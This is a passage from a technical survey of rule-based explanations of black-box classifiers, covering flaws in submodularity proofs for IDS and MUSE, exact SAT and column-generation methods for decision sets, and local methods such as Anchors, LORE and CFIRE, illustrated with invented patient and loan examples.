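Rule X alone has a feature overlap of 0. Adding rule Z raises it to 1, because Z makes exercise an outer condition and exercise is also in X's inner condition. A set containing X and Y already has a feature overlap of 1. Adding Z to that set leaves the overlap at 1, because Z adds no new outer condition and no outer condition tests tiredness.

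Rule Z therefore adds a penalty of one point when added to X and none when added to X and Y. Submodularity requires the penalty to be at least as high in the larger set. If the three rules cover different people, no other term offsets this difference, so the whole score is not submodular. Existing rules can reduce the penalty for a new one, because each outer condition counts only once however many rules share it. The proof assumes that they can only increase it.

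This error probably matters less in practice. Feature overlap is usually a small number, while cover and disagreement can each count thousands of people, so with similar weights the overlap rarely determines which rules are selected. IDS is not affected because it has no outer conditions.

Later work has reused the argument. *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (2020) applies it to two-level rule sets that describe what people could change to reverse a decision against them. Its proof follows the same steps, including subtracting each penalty from an upper bound. *Global Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) repeats that the search needs these properties for its guarantee. It also tests a simpler score, accuracy minus a weighted cost, because the original weights are hard to tune, not because of any doubt about the proof.

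### Repairing the proofs

The simplest repair is to fix the outer conditions before choosing inner rules. This removes the limit on the number of outer conditions. Feature overlap also becomes a fixed penalty for each rule, provided it is measured against all the chosen outer conditions, whether or not any rule uses them. The limit on length only filters the candidates, so one limit remains, and the guarantee rises from 0.19 to 0.25.

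This suits users who already know which groups they want to compare. For example, if there are eight possible outer conditions on smoking and exercise, there are only 56 ways to choose five of them. A program could search for inner rules under each choice and keep the best result. With 1,000 possible outer conditions, there are about 8 × 10¹² choices of five, so the program would have to shortlist the conditions first.

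Another fix is to count feature overlap only between the two conditions of the same rule. Rules X, Y and Z would then incur no overlap penalty in any combination. The score would also no longer penalise a rule for the heading of a different block, but the limit on outer conditions would still need to be addressed.

The decision-set version of the method by Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani avoids both errors, although they do not present it as a correction. It builds a plain decision set, rewards cover, penalises disagreement and limits only the number of rules. It still adds a constant to keep the score from going negative, so its guarantee has the same weakness as IDS's.

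A meaningful guarantee requires a score that starts at zero and never falls as rules are added. One option is to discard every candidate rule that disagrees with the black box too often, say on more than 20% of the people it covers, and then choose up to 20 of the remaining rules to cover as many people as possible. A greedy method repeatedly adds the rule that covers the most new people. Feige and colleagues note that it reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible cover. The score includes no constants, so an empty explanation scores 0%. However, this approach doesn't discourage overlap, so the chosen rules may conflict.

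Once the greedy method has finished, diminishing returns also give an upper limit on what any other choice of rules could achieve. Suppose the 20 chosen rules cover 30,000 of 33,000 people. Count how many new people each unused candidate would cover, and suppose the 20 largest counts add up to 1,200. Any other 20 rules could add at most 1,200 people to the current cover, so no choice of 20 rules covers more than 31,200. The greedy result is therefore at least 96% as good as the best one, a much stronger guarantee than the general 63%.

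### Algorithms with better guarantees

A better algorithm than smooth local search already existed in 2016, when Lakkaraju and colleagues called smooth local search the best known for their type of problem. *A Deterministic Algorithm for Maximizing Submodular Functions* (Dobzinski and Mor, 2015) credits Buchbinder and colleagues with a randomized algorithm from 2012 that reaches 1/2 of the optimum on average. According to *Bounds on Double-Sided Myopic Algorithms for Unconstrained Non-monotone Submodular Maximization* (2013), no method can improve on 1/2 in general without exponentially many score evaluations.

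The algorithm processes each candidate rule once. It keeps a small set, which starts empty, and a large set, which starts with every candidate. For each rule, it computes how much the score would rise if the rule were added to the small set and how much it would rise if the rule were removed from the large one. It then makes one of these changes at random, with probabilities proportional to the two gains, treating a negative gain as zero. By the end, the two sets are the same.

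In the three-rule example, adding rule 1 to the empty set gains 33 points, and removing it from the full set raises the score from 14 to 41, a gain of 27. The algorithm therefore keeps rule 1 with probability 33/(33 + 27), or 55%. If it keeps rule 1, it rejects the other two rules and ends with 33 points. If it rejects rule 1, it keeps the other two and ends with 41. The expected score is 36.6, or 89% of the optimum.

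This algorithm could replace smooth local search in IDS, which has no hard limits on the set. For problems with a single matroid limit, *A Tight Combinatorial Algorithm for Submodular Maximization Subject to a Matroid Constraint* (2012) credits Feldman, Naor and Schwartz with a method that guarantees 1/e (about 37%) of the optimum, compared with 25% for the search by Lee and colleagues. But a higher guarantee makes no practical difference while the constants remain in the score, because the empty set already scores more than 99% of the optimum.

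### Measuring how well the search works

Even without a useful guarantee, delete-and-exchange is a practical heuristic. MUSE explanations agreed with a neural network on about 80% of cases with an average of ten predicates per rule, whereas competing methods needed at least 20 predicates per rule to reach the same agreement. This is evidence that the score and the search work well together, but it doesn't show how close the explanations found were to the best possible ones.

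A direct way to test the search is to shorten the candidate list until a program can score every possible set. With 20 candidates there are 1,048,576 sets, and the best of them can be compared with the set the search finds. The comparison should leave out the constants, since they make every result look nearly perfect. A search that does well on 20 candidates may still do poorly on two million, but doing poorly on 20 would be a clear warning.

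On the full list, users can run the search several times from different starting rules and compare the scores and the rules. If the scores differ a lot, some runs stopped at poor local optima. If the scores are close but the rules differ, several explanations fit about equally well, so a reader should not take any one of them as the only description of the black box.

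## Faster and exact ways to compute decision sets

The original IDS program is too slow for many datasets, and its local search gives no useful measure of how far the result is from the best one. PyIDS runs the same search more efficiently. Other researchers have replaced local search with solvers, which can prove for some datasets that no smaller decision set fits.

### PyIDS

During a search, IDS scores many sets that share rules. For each set, the original program recomputed which cases each rule covered and which cases each pair of rules shared. PyIDS, by Filip and Kliegr, computes these once and stores them. On the small iris flower dataset, PyIDS took about four seconds to choose from 35 candidate rules, several orders of magnitude faster than the original. On the Titanic passenger data, both programs selected the same rules with deterministic search.

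However, 35 is a very short candidate list. The number of overlaps to store grows with the square of the number of rules, so 35 rules form 595 pairs, 6,000 rules form about 18 million, and the two million triples in the earlier MUSE example would form about two trillion. Filip and Kliegr also tried public datasets about as large as those in the 2016 paper, but both programs were too slow, which they note is hard to reconcile with the experiments reported in 2016. *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* also reports that the original code became impractical above 1,000 candidate rules.

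### Describing a decision set to a logic solver

In 2018, Alexey Ignatiev and three co-authors criticised existing ways of computing decision sets, including IDS, for overlapping rules, long explanations, poor accuracy and slow running times. A logical constraint can forbid overlap, which IDS only penalises. Later tests in *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* support the complaint about accuracy. The paper ran IDS on the seven datasets with short enough candidate lists, and its own method was more accurate on six of them. On banknote data, its method scored 99% and IDS scored 65%. The comparison was somewhat unfair to IDS because the IDS code was written for ranges of numbers and the test used thresholds.

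Ignatiev and his co-authors instead used a SAT solver, a program that takes logical constraints on true-or-false variables and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. Their method finds the smallest number of rules that reproduce every label in a table. Ignatiev, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets*, report that this method significantly outperformed the smooth local search in IDS.

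A decision set with the fewest possible rules may still contain very long ones. In *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2020) argue that three rules with 100 conditions each are probably harder to understand than five rules with 20 each. They therefore minimise total size, which is the number of conditions across all rules plus one for each rule's label.

Here is a made-up table of four patients to show how their method works:

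| Patient | Insomnia | Tiredness | Melancholy | Black box's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | Depression |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | Healthy |
| C | Yes | No | No | Healthy |
| D | No | No | Yes | Healthy |

Yu and colleagues write a decision set as a row of slots. Each slot holds a test or a label, and a label ends the current rule. Three kinds of variable describe the row:

- s records which feature a slot tests, or that the slot holds a label.
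- t records whether the test requires the feature to be present or absent, or which of the two labels the slot holds.
- v records whether a given patient has passed all the tests in the current rule before that slot.

With seven slots, the four patients and three features need 28 + 7 + 28 = 63 variables, plus some auxiliary ones. The solver then has to satisfy these constraints:

- Every slot holds exactly one test or label, and the last slot holds a label.
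- All patients match at the start of each rule. After a test, only those who matched before and pass the test still match.
- Every patient who still matches at a label has that label in the table.
- Every patient still matches at one label or more.

The third constraint forces the rules to agree with the black box, and the fourth ensures that they cover everyone in the table. One solution is:

| Slot | Content | Patients who match on reaching it |
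|---|---|---|
| 1 | Insomnia | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | Tiredness | A, C |
| 3 | Label: depression | A |
| 4 | No tiredness | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | Label: healthy | C, D |
| 6 | Melancholy | A, B, C, D |
| 7 | Label: healthy | B, D |

To find the smallest set, the program runs the solver with one slot, then two, and so on until it finds a solution. The solver proves that one to six slots are not enough, so seven is the minimum. We can check this by hand. No single test separates A from the other three patients, so the depression rule needs two tests and a label. B and C have no feature value in common, so each needs its own rule, with at least one test and a label.

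Yu and colleagues can also solve the problem with a MaxSAT solver, which must satisfy all the hard constraints and satisfies the soft ones as far as possible. The program includes more slots than should be needed, and each slot has a soft constraint that it stay empty. Either way, it is faster to find the rules for each label separately. In the example, this means finding one set of size three and another of size four, which together are still the smallest possible.

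### Listing the rules before choosing them

The size of the encoding grows with the product of the numbers of slots, cases and features. For 50 slots, 33,000 cases and 100 features, that product is 165 million. Ignatiev, Lam and colleagues reduce it by having the solver find one rule at a time, which removes the number of slots from the product. Their method then chooses among the rules found.

In the example, a depression rule must cover patient A, so it can only use the tests "insomnia", "tiredness" and "no melancholy". It needs "tiredness" to exclude C, and either "insomnia" or "no melancholy" to exclude B. These tests also exclude D. This leaves two possible rules, "insomnia and tiredness" and "tiredness and no melancholy". For the healthy patients, the solver finds three rules with one test each. "No insomnia" and "melancholy" both cover B and D, and "no tiredness" covers C and D.

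The second stage selects the smallest collection of rules that covers every patient, a standard problem called set cover. To speed this up, the program keeps only one rule from each group that covers the same patients, such as "no insomnia" and "melancholy". This reduced the average number of rules in the experiments from 19,604 to 564.

Ignatiev and colleagues compared the methods on 1,065 tables, made from 71 datasets by dividing the numeric values and the cases in different ways. The datasets had 14 to 67,557 cases and 3 to 384 yes-or-no features. Each program had 30 minutes per table.

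| Method | What it minimises | Tables solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ignatiev and co-authors, 2018 | Number of rules | 578 |
| The same, with a second step | Number of rules, then tests | 398 |
| Yu and colleagues, 2020 | Total size | 351 |
| Ignatiev and colleagues, 2021 | Total size | 800 |

On tables that both methods solved, minimising the number of rules produced sets with an average size of 116, compared with 62 when minimising total size.

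### Allowing some errors

A decision set that reproduces every label may be too long to read. Yu and colleagues therefore also offer a "sparse" version that minimises

errors + Λ × size

where an error is a case with a wrong label or no label, and Λ is the number of errors that one more test or label must remove to be worthwhile. They set Λ as a share of the cases. If the share is 0.5% and there are 33,000 people, each test or label has to correct at least 165 of them. A rule with three tests has a size of four, so it must correct 660 people, which raises fidelity by two percentage points.

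With a share of 50%, the program solved 1,024 of the 1,065 tables, but more than 400 of its solutions gave every case the same label and so explained nothing. On the tables that every program in the comparison solved, the sparse sets computed with this share were 67% accurate on new cases, compared with 86% for sets that fitted the training labels perfectly. Smaller shares give more accurate sets but make the problem harder to solve.

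*MLIC* (Malioutov and Meel, 2018) uses a MaxSAT solver in a similar way, but fixes the number of rules in advance and describes only one label. Each case has a "noise" variable, and setting it to true allows the rules to mislabel that case. The solver minimises the number of tests plus λ for every noise variable set to true. In the four-patient example, one rule for depression needs two tests to label everyone correctly, for a total of 2. Testing only for tiredness mislabels patient B, for a total of 1 + λ, so the longer rule is better if λ is above 1.

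Malioutov and Meel suggest that short rules like these can also explain black boxes, although their experiments used true labels. They stopped each run after 2,000 seconds and took the best answer so far:

| Dataset | Cases | Yes-or-no features | Seconds | MLIC accuracy | RIPPER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 49,990 | 1,050 | 2,000 | 95.8% | 93.8% |
| Adult (income) | 32,560 | 262 | 2,000 | 75.5% | 85.2% |
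| Pima (diabetes) | 760 | 134 | 2,000 | 73.6% | 77.4% |
| Ionosphere | 350 | 564 | 15 | 88.9% | 88.6% |

RIPPER is an older method that builds rules step by step without any guarantee. On the Twitter data, MLIC's rules were more accurate and much shorter, using 15 tests compared with about 79 for RIPPER's. On the income data, RIPPER was about ten percentage points more accurate and took half a second. MLIC reached the time limit on five of the nine datasets, including the small diabetes table, so its answers there may not be optimal.

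### Generating rules only when they help

Column generation avoids listing all the candidates. *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* uses it to find rules for one label, with a limit on their total size. The method works like this:

1. Start with a few rules, or none.
2. Solve an easier version of the problem that allows fractions of rules, such as half of one rule and half of another.
3. Use the solution to calculate a price for each case that should get the label. The price measures how much the total error would fall if that case no longer needed a rule.
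4. Search for a new rule that covers cases with a high total price, covers few cases wrongly and is short. Add it and return to step 2.
5. When no new rule helps, choose the best whole rules from those generated.

For example, suppose a possible rule covers five "depression" patients with a value of 0.8 each, which adds 4. It also covers one healthy patient, which subtracts 1. The rule's size is 4 (three tests plus a constant 1), and at 0.25 per unit this subtracts another 1. The total is +2, so the rule is worth adding.

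Because the rules do not come from Apriori, they have no support threshold to meet. The 300 patients on a rare drug in the earlier example could get their own rule if it removed enough errors.

The easier version of the problem also provides a much more useful guarantee than those for IDS and MUSE. Allowing fractions cannot raise the lowest possible error. If that error is 41.3 with fractions, any set of whole rules within the size limit must have an error of at least 42. A set with an error of 45 is therefore at most 3 above the best. The error counts each missed case once and each wrongly covered case once for every rule that covers it, so it can be higher than the number of mislabelled cases.

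This guarantee holds only if the search for new rules finishes, which in practice limited it to datasets with up to about 2,000 cases and a few hundred yes-or-no features. On larger datasets, the program searched random samples of cases and features and stopped after a few minutes. With five minutes per run, it gave a better trade-off between accuracy and size than three competing methods on seven of 15 datasets. A follow-up, *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (2021), also stops at a time limit, and when it does, it cannot certify that the result is optimal.

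More recent work on large datasets still gives up exactness for speed. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a 2025 method that generates rules for a weighted sum. Finding the best new rule is NP-hard, so the method uses a fast decision-tree procedure instead. Researchers are also still working on integer programming for rules, as in *Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2026).

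Exact methods may not improve much on greedy ones. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026) notes that when researchers can compute the optimum, greedy methods often reach it or come close. The evidence it cites comes from decision trees, so it may not apply to decision sets. The same paper describes both IDS and a 2021 method by Yang and colleagues as based on submodular scores.

### When the labels come from a black box

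Exact methods that fit every label cannot handle identical cases with different labels, so Ignatiev and colleagues first remove the cases with the minority label from each group of identical cases. A black box's labels usually contain no such conflicts if the table includes every feature the black box uses.

Dividing numbers into ranges can bring the conflicts back. For example, two otherwise identical patients aged 52 and 58 may get different labels even though both count as "50 to 59". Counting these conflicts gives an upper limit on fidelity without running a solver. If ten patients have identical rows and the black box labels seven of them "healthy" and three "depression", any explanation will get at least three wrong. A limit well below 100% is a reason to use narrower ranges.

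If there are no conflicts, a decision set can always fit perfectly, but it may be too large to read. Ignatiev and colleagues' program found minimum-size sets that still contained thousands of tests and labels. For the black box with ten pairs of conditions in an earlier section, even the shortest set with explicit rules for both labels has 1,034 rules.

A proof that no short decision set matches a black box is useful in itself. Suppose a solver shows that no decision set of size 40 or less reproduces a black box's answers for 500 patients. Then any set that small, built from the same features by any program, must give the wrong answer for at least one patient or leave one out. If the solver were matching recorded diagnoses instead of the black box's answers, the same result might only mean that the records contain mistakes.

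A decision set that fits the table perfectly may still not fit the black box perfectly. The seven-slot solution above gives conflicting labels to a patient with all three symptoms, and no label to a patient who is only tired. Replacing "melancholy" with "no insomnia" removes the conflict and the gap without changing the set's size or its fit to the table. This table has four smallest sets, two of which have a conflict and a gap. A program that keeps one rule from each group of equivalent rules might return any of the four.

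With only a table of past diagnoses, there might be no way to choose between the four versions, but a black box can label the two missing patients. If it labels the one with all three symptoms "depression" and the one who is only tired "healthy", only the version with "no insomnia" still fits. More generally, a user can look for inputs on which equally small sets disagree, have the black box label them, add the labels to the table and run the solver again. The inputs should be realistic, for the reasons given earlier.

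### Choosing a method

For a table with a few hundred or a few thousand cases, the two-stage method of Ignatiev and colleagues is a good starting point. If the smallest perfect set is too long, the sparse version or column generation can find a shorter set. Column generation produces rules for only one label, so a reader who wants explicit rules for both has to run it twice and check the results for conflicts.

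On large tables, a quick method such as RIPPER may be the only practical choice. In Yu and colleagues' tests, RIPPER solved 1,048 of the 1,065 tables, and its decision sets had an average size of 35. CN2 solved 975, but its decision sets had an average size of 598, far too long for an explanation. Siala and colleagues ran their conflict check on decision sets from the Orange toolkit, but it can follow any of these methods because it needs only the finished rules.

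None of the solvers in this section builds two-level decision sets directly. If a user has chosen outer conditions that do not overlap, such as four groups by age and sex, a program can solve each group as a separate, smaller problem. The combined inner rules are then the smallest possible for those groups. If one group is too large or complicated to solve exactly, the program can use a quick method for that group and still give exact results for the others.

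## Explaining a single decision or a chosen subgroup

A doctor who has a decision set for a whole classifier can use it to explain one patient's label by reading the conditions of the rules that cover the patient. This takes no further computation, but its usefulness depends on whether one rule, no rule, or several rules with different labels cover the patient.

### Looking up one patient

The depression rules in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) show how the lookup works. A 40-year-old man belongs in the block for men under 50. If he has had depression before but has no insomnia or melancholy, one rule covers him and labels him "healthy". The explanation is that the network tends to give this label to men under 50 with past depression but no insomnia or melancholy.

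If he has never had depression, no rule covers him, and he gets the default label, which is the one the network gave most often to the people the rules left out. That label doesn't explain the network's decision about him, so the doctor should use one of the methods for single cases below.

A 60-year-old man fits neither of the two named groups, so the "Default" block applies to him. If he has past depression and insomnia, doesn't exercise and isn't tired, one rule covers him and labels him "depression". If he sleeps well and hasn't gained weight, no rule covers him, because every rule in that block requires either insomnia or weight gain.

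A person can get the default label because information is missing, even if the rules would otherwise cover him. Under DMG's *PMML 4.1*, a standard file format for exchanging predictive models, a rule does not apply if missing values leave its condition unknown. If nobody recorded whether the 60-year-old has insomnia, he would get the default label, even though that answer might bring him under a rule.

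No two of the printed rules with different labels can cover the same person, so a conflict needs an invented rule. Suppose the "Default" block also labelled people "healthy" if they exercise and have not gained weight. A man of 60 who meets both conditions but has a family history of depression, insomnia, melancholy and tiredness would then satisfy two conflicting rules. Lakkaraju and colleagues would choose the one that agrees with the network more often:

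| Rule | People covered | Agrees with the network | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family history, insomnia, melancholy, tiredness: depression | 500 | 460 | 92% |
| Exercise, no weight gain: healthy | 2,000 | 1,700 | 85% |

The tie-breaking function picks the first rule, so the man gets "depression". But these rates are averages over everyone each rule covers, and the people who satisfy both rules may be unusual. If there are 30 of them, the network could label all 30 "healthy", since the first rule makes 40 mistakes, and the tie-breaking function would then be wrong about all of them.

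Other software may settle the conflict differently. The strategies DMG lists include taking the first rule that applies and taking the one with the greatest weight, so two programs can give the same man different labels from the same rules. It is safer to show the doctor both rules and get the label from the network itself.

### Checking the label against the black box

The doctor should make this check even when only one rule covers the patient, because a decision set with 85% fidelity labels 15% of patients differently from the black box, and the rule does not show which ones.

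Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, measured how often a decision tree's label differs from the black box's. They fitted one tree to the black boxes' labels for all the test cases in a dataset, then compared the tree's labels with the black boxes' on those cases. The labels matched for 90.1% of people in income data, 90.2% in data on defendants and 88.0% in credit data. About one in ten of the tree's explanations was therefore for a decision the black box had not made, even though the tree was tested on the same cases it was fitted to.

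The doctor can check the rule against the patient's decision with one query to the black box. If the black box's label differs from the rule's, the rule cannot explain the decision, but the doctor learns that this patient is an exception to a common pattern. If the labels agree, the doctor can keep the facts in the rule fixed, change other facts and query again. The label should usually stay the same. Changing a fact in the rule is a different test, because the rule makes no prediction about people who don't meet its conditions.

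A stricter kind of local explanation is a set of facts that guarantees the label. For a classifier κ, a case v with label c, and a set X of features, Siala and colleagues use this definition:

for every possible case z, if zᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in X, then κ(z) = c

X is called a weak abductive explanation, or simply an abductive explanation if no feature in X can be left out. If no rules conflict, the features in any rule that covers the instance form a weak abductive explanation.

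The covering rule may still be longer than necessary. For the 40-year-old man without insomnia or melancholy, it tests age, sex, past depression, insomnia and melancholy. If the default label is "healthy", his age, sex and lack of insomnia are enough to guarantee that label, because the only rule that labels men under 50 "depression" requires insomnia. An unnecessary test is easier to spot in an example from Siala and colleagues, where a rule requires a person to have a salary and be over 10, although only people of 18 or over have salaries according to the background facts.

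These guarantees apply to the decision set's label. When the decision set is a surrogate for a black box, κ is the surrogate, so the black box may still give a different label to a patient who meets every condition.

### Asking about a chosen subgroup

A doctor may want to know how the depression network classifies people who smoke and don't exercise, but the network's general explanation has no outer condition about smoking. MUSE lets users name the features that should define the groups. It then limits the candidate outer conditions to those features, while the inner conditions can still use the full list of candidates. The penalty for feature overlap makes the inner rules less likely to test smoking or exercise again.

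Lakkaraju and colleagues simulated this choice by picking features at random in 100 runs. For comparison, they made versions of IDS and Bayesian Decision Lists that split the data by every combination of the chosen features' values and fitted separate rules to each part. Choosing smoking and exercise, for example, produces four separate decision sets or lists.

| Compared with | Fewer rules in MUSE | Shorter rules in MUSE |
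|---|---|---|
| IDS, fitted separately in each subgroup | 22.02% | 17.53% |
| Bayesian Decision Lists, fitted separately in each subgroup | 38.39% | 26.28% |

On average, if MUSE needed 20 rules, the IDS version would need about 26 and the decision lists about 32 to reach the same fidelity. Lakkaraju and colleagues attribute the difference to MUSE choosing the groups and the rules together. The competing methods had to explain every combination separately, even if the black box treated two of the groups alike. MUSE could use one broad group, such as all smokers, and state each rule for it only once.

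That freedom can also be a drawback, because MUSE restricts which features define the groups but does not guarantee a block for any particular group. Someone who asks about smokers who don't exercise may get a block for all smokers. To be sure of an answer, the user has to set the outer condition in advance and fit the inner rules to that group alone. The simulation also used random features, so it shows only that tailored explanations can be compact. A later section covers a small study of whether they help people.

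Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan developed E-Map, which lets the user choose a region and then splits it into parts, each with one explanation that applies throughout. They tested it on four kinds of classifier, using data on heart disease and diabetes. E-Map suits a user who knows which patients to examine but not which features separate them.

### Anchors: a condition that holds the prediction in place

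Piaggesi et al. point out in *Explanations Go Linear* that global surrogates often miss complex patterns. A method that only has to explain one case can concentrate its queries on similar cases. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) search for a condition, called an anchor, that the case meets and that almost always produces the same prediction, whatever the other features are. For a program that judged whether sentences were positive or negative, one anchor was the presence of both "not" and "bad", which almost always led the program to judge a sentence positive.

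Let x be the case, f the black box and z a variant of the case, drawn at random from a distribution D. A condition A has

precision(A) = Pr[f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A]

coverage(A) = Pr[z satisfies A]

Precision is the share of variants meeting the condition that get the same label as x. Coverage is the share of all variants that meet the condition. For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues make variants by keeping the facts in A and taking the rest of the row from other records. An anchor must satisfy

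Pr[precision(A) ≥ τ] ≥ 1 − δ

with τ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05 in their experiments. The two numbers have different jobs. τ is how often the prediction must hold among the variants, and δ allows for the fact that the program estimates precision from a limited sample. Among the conditions that pass, the method prefers the one with the highest coverage.

A simple version of the search adds one test at a time. Suppose the network labels a man with insomnia, melancholy and tiredness "depression", and made-up queries give these precisions:

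| Condition | Precision |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Insomnia | 55% |
| Tiredness | 60% |
| Melancholy | 70% |
| Melancholy and tiredness | 82% |
| Melancholy and insomnia | 97% |

The search picks melancholy first, then adds insomnia and stops if the sample is large enough to rule out a true precision below 95%. To save queries, the program focuses its sampling on the candidate that looks best and the one that could still turn out to be better, until one is clearly better or the possible difference is small. The full method keeps ten candidates at each step instead of one, since the best first test may not belong to the best anchor. Each explanation took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

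Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors with three types of model on datasets about income, reoffending and loans. Average precision on new cases was between 93.4% and 99.7%. It fell just short of 95% for two of the three models on the reoffending data, but this does not contradict the guarantee, which covers variants drawn from D, not future people. Average coverage ranged from 1.1% to 28.6%, so some anchors applied to few people other than the one they explained.

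Anchors can become very long when a case is close to the boundary between two labels. One model gave a man a 57% probability of earning more than $50,000. The record held 12 facts about him, and his anchor had nine conditions, including his country, race, marital status, occupation and education. An anchor this long mainly shows that the model could easily have decided the other way.

Two anchors with different labels can also cover the same person. Ribeiro and colleagues consider this unlikely because anchors are so precise, whereas Siala and colleagues found that Anchors does not prevent it. Both are right. If two anchors A and B use the same distribution and are each at least 95% precise, every case they share is an error for at least one of them, so

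Pr[A and B] ≤ 0.05 × (Pr[A] + Pr[B])

Two anchors that each cover 10% of people can therefore share at most 1% of people. Few people fall in the overlap of any one pair, but a hospital that collects hundreds of anchors has tens of thousands of pairs.

### LORE: a rule and the nearest ways out

LORE, the method that Guidotti and colleagues proposed, explains why a case got its label and also looks for small changes that would reverse it. It works like this:

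1. Make many copies of the case and change some of their values at random, or swap values between copies.
2. Query the black box, keep the copies that are close to the original case, and repeat for ten generations. One run favours copies with the same label as the case and another favours copies with the opposite label, which gives about 1,000 neighbours in total.
3. Fit a small decision tree to the neighbours and the black box's labels for them.
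4. Follow the case down the tree. The tests on its path form the rule.
5. Find the paths that lead to the other label, and keep those with the fewest tests that the case fails. These are the counterfactual rules.

The second step matters because the neighbours in a random sample might nearly all have the same label, and a tree trained on them would show little about where the boundary lies.

Guidotti and colleagues give the example of a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 who is refused a loan. The rule is that the model refuses clerks of 25 or under with an income of 900 or less. The tree has four paths to a loan:

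| Path to a loan | Tests the applicant fails |
|---|---|
| 25 or under, clerk, income above 900 | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 25, another type of job | 1 |
| Over 25, another type of job, income up to 1,500 | 2 |
| Over 25, income above 1,500 | 2 |

LORE keeps the first two. The applicant could earn slightly more than 900 or change to another type of job. But counting failed tests ignores how hard each change is, so raising income by 101 counts the same as changing to another type of job. Some changes are impossible. For a system that scores defendants, one explanation listed being African-American among the reasons for a "high risk" score, and being of a different race among the changes that would reverse it. That change is useless as advice, but listing it could help someone investigating discrimination.

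The local trees matched the black box on the case being explained somewhat more often than the global trees did, at 94.2% against 90.2% for defendants and 92.5% against 88.0% for credit. They were also shallower, with about five levels instead of 12 for defendants. Even a tree built around one person can mislabel that person, so its label still needs to be checked against the black box's.

The counterfactual rules were much less reliable. Guidotti and colleagues used them to construct cases that should get the opposite label, and on average the tree and the black box agreed on only 58.8% of these. This may be partly because each case is changed as little as possible, so it lies right beside the tree's boundary, where a small error in the boundary changes the label. The clerk who raises his income to 901 might be refused again. Anyone passing on such advice should first query the black box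 with the changed case and, if the decision stays the same, try a larger change.

LORE and Anchors both use random variants, so repeated runs can produce different explanations. Guidotti and colleagues ran each method ten times on the same cases and compared which features the rules used. A score of 1 means the rules used the same features in every run. For a support vector machine (a standard type of classifier), LORE scored 0.82 and Anchors 0.32 on the credit data. On the defendant data, LORE scored 0.71 and Anchors 0.70 for the same type of model.

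### What each kind of explanation promises

| | Two-level decision set | Anchors | LORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to | Records of many people | Random variants of one case | Generated neighbours of one case |
| Minimum agreement for each rule | None | Chosen by the user, usually 95% | None |
| Work for each new person | Look up the rules | A new search with many queries | New neighbours and a new tree |
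| Suggests changes | No | No | Yes, but they need checking |

A decision set can have a good overall score and still contain an inaccurate rule, because mistakes about a small group barely lower the score. Only Anchors sets a minimum precision for the rule that a particular person sees, and that minimum is reliable only if the altered versions of that person's data used to estimate it are realistic.

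A global set has the advantage of consistency. Two patients in the same situation get the same rule, and a doctor can see how it fits with the rules for everyone else. Separate local explanations might give these patients different reasons, because of chance in the sampling. A practical approach is to look up the global rule first, check its label, and run a local method for patients whom the rules leave out, mislabel or put in conflict. (The next section covers local rule sets designed to stay faithful when the cases change.)

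### Combining local explanations into a global set

Local explanations can also be used to build a global one. Ribeiro and colleagues did this by choosing the anchors that together cover as many cases as possible. For one model of reoffending, a single anchor covered 4.8% of people on average, while ten anchors chosen this way covered about half. Verma and Gupta also drew their candidate conditions, described in an earlier section, from local explanations.

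*CFIRE* (2025) uses a different kind of local explanation, in which a program gives each feature a weight for its influence on one prediction. The method treats each label separately, in five steps:

1. Collect the cases to which the black box gave the label.
2. Compute the feature weights for each case, and mark a feature as important if it has more than 1% of the total weight, ignoring signs.
3. Find sets of features that are important together in at least 1% of these cases.
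4. For each set, draw the smallest box around the values of the cases concerned. If the box contains too many cases with other labels, use a decision tree to divide it into smaller boxes.
5. Choose boxes greedily until they cover as many of the cases as possible. Each box becomes a rule.

The third step resembles Apriori, but it looks for features that matter together instead of values that occur together. It also keeps only closed sets, which are sets that no further feature can join without losing some of the cases. Suppose the black box labels four patients "depression", and these features are important:

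| Patient | Important features |
|---|---|
| 1 | Sleep, tiredness, age |
| 2 | Sleep, tiredness, age |
| 3 | Sleep, tiredness |
| 4 | Age, weight |

With a threshold of two patients, seven sets qualify: sleep, tiredness and age on their own, the three pairs of these features, and all three together. Only three of these sets are closed: "sleep and tiredness", "age", and "sleep, tiredness and age". Tiredness on its own is not closed because sleep is also important for every patient for whom tiredness is important. Dropping the four sets that are not closed loses no information about which patients share which features, and it makes longer combinations practical to consider.

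If patients 1 to 3 slept for three to five hours and scored 7 to 9 for tiredness, the set "sleep and tiredness" gives the rule "if sleep is three to five hours and tiredness is 7 to 9, then depression". The rule does not cover someone who slept for two hours, because the method had no such case. This avoids unsupported claims about extreme values but leaves gaps in the explanation.

The experiments covered 700 neural networks, 50 for each of 14 datasets. *CFIRE* counted an explanation as complete if it had a rule for every label and was right more often than chance. Its own method met this standard for all but 13 networks, while a selection of anchors with the same number of rules failed for 564. With no limit on the number of rules, anchors failed for only 65 networks but needed 2.2 times as many rules on average. Unlimited anchors also had a better combined score for errors and coverage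 on eight of the 14 datasets, so the main advantage of *CFIRE* is that it needs fewer rules.

It was also usually faster. On an email dataset with 57 features, extracting rules took about three minutes, compared with about two hours for Anchors. Coverage was weakest on some of the datasets with more than two labels. On wine data, the rules were correct in about 85% of the cases they covered, but the score that also accounts for uncovered cases was only 0.66.

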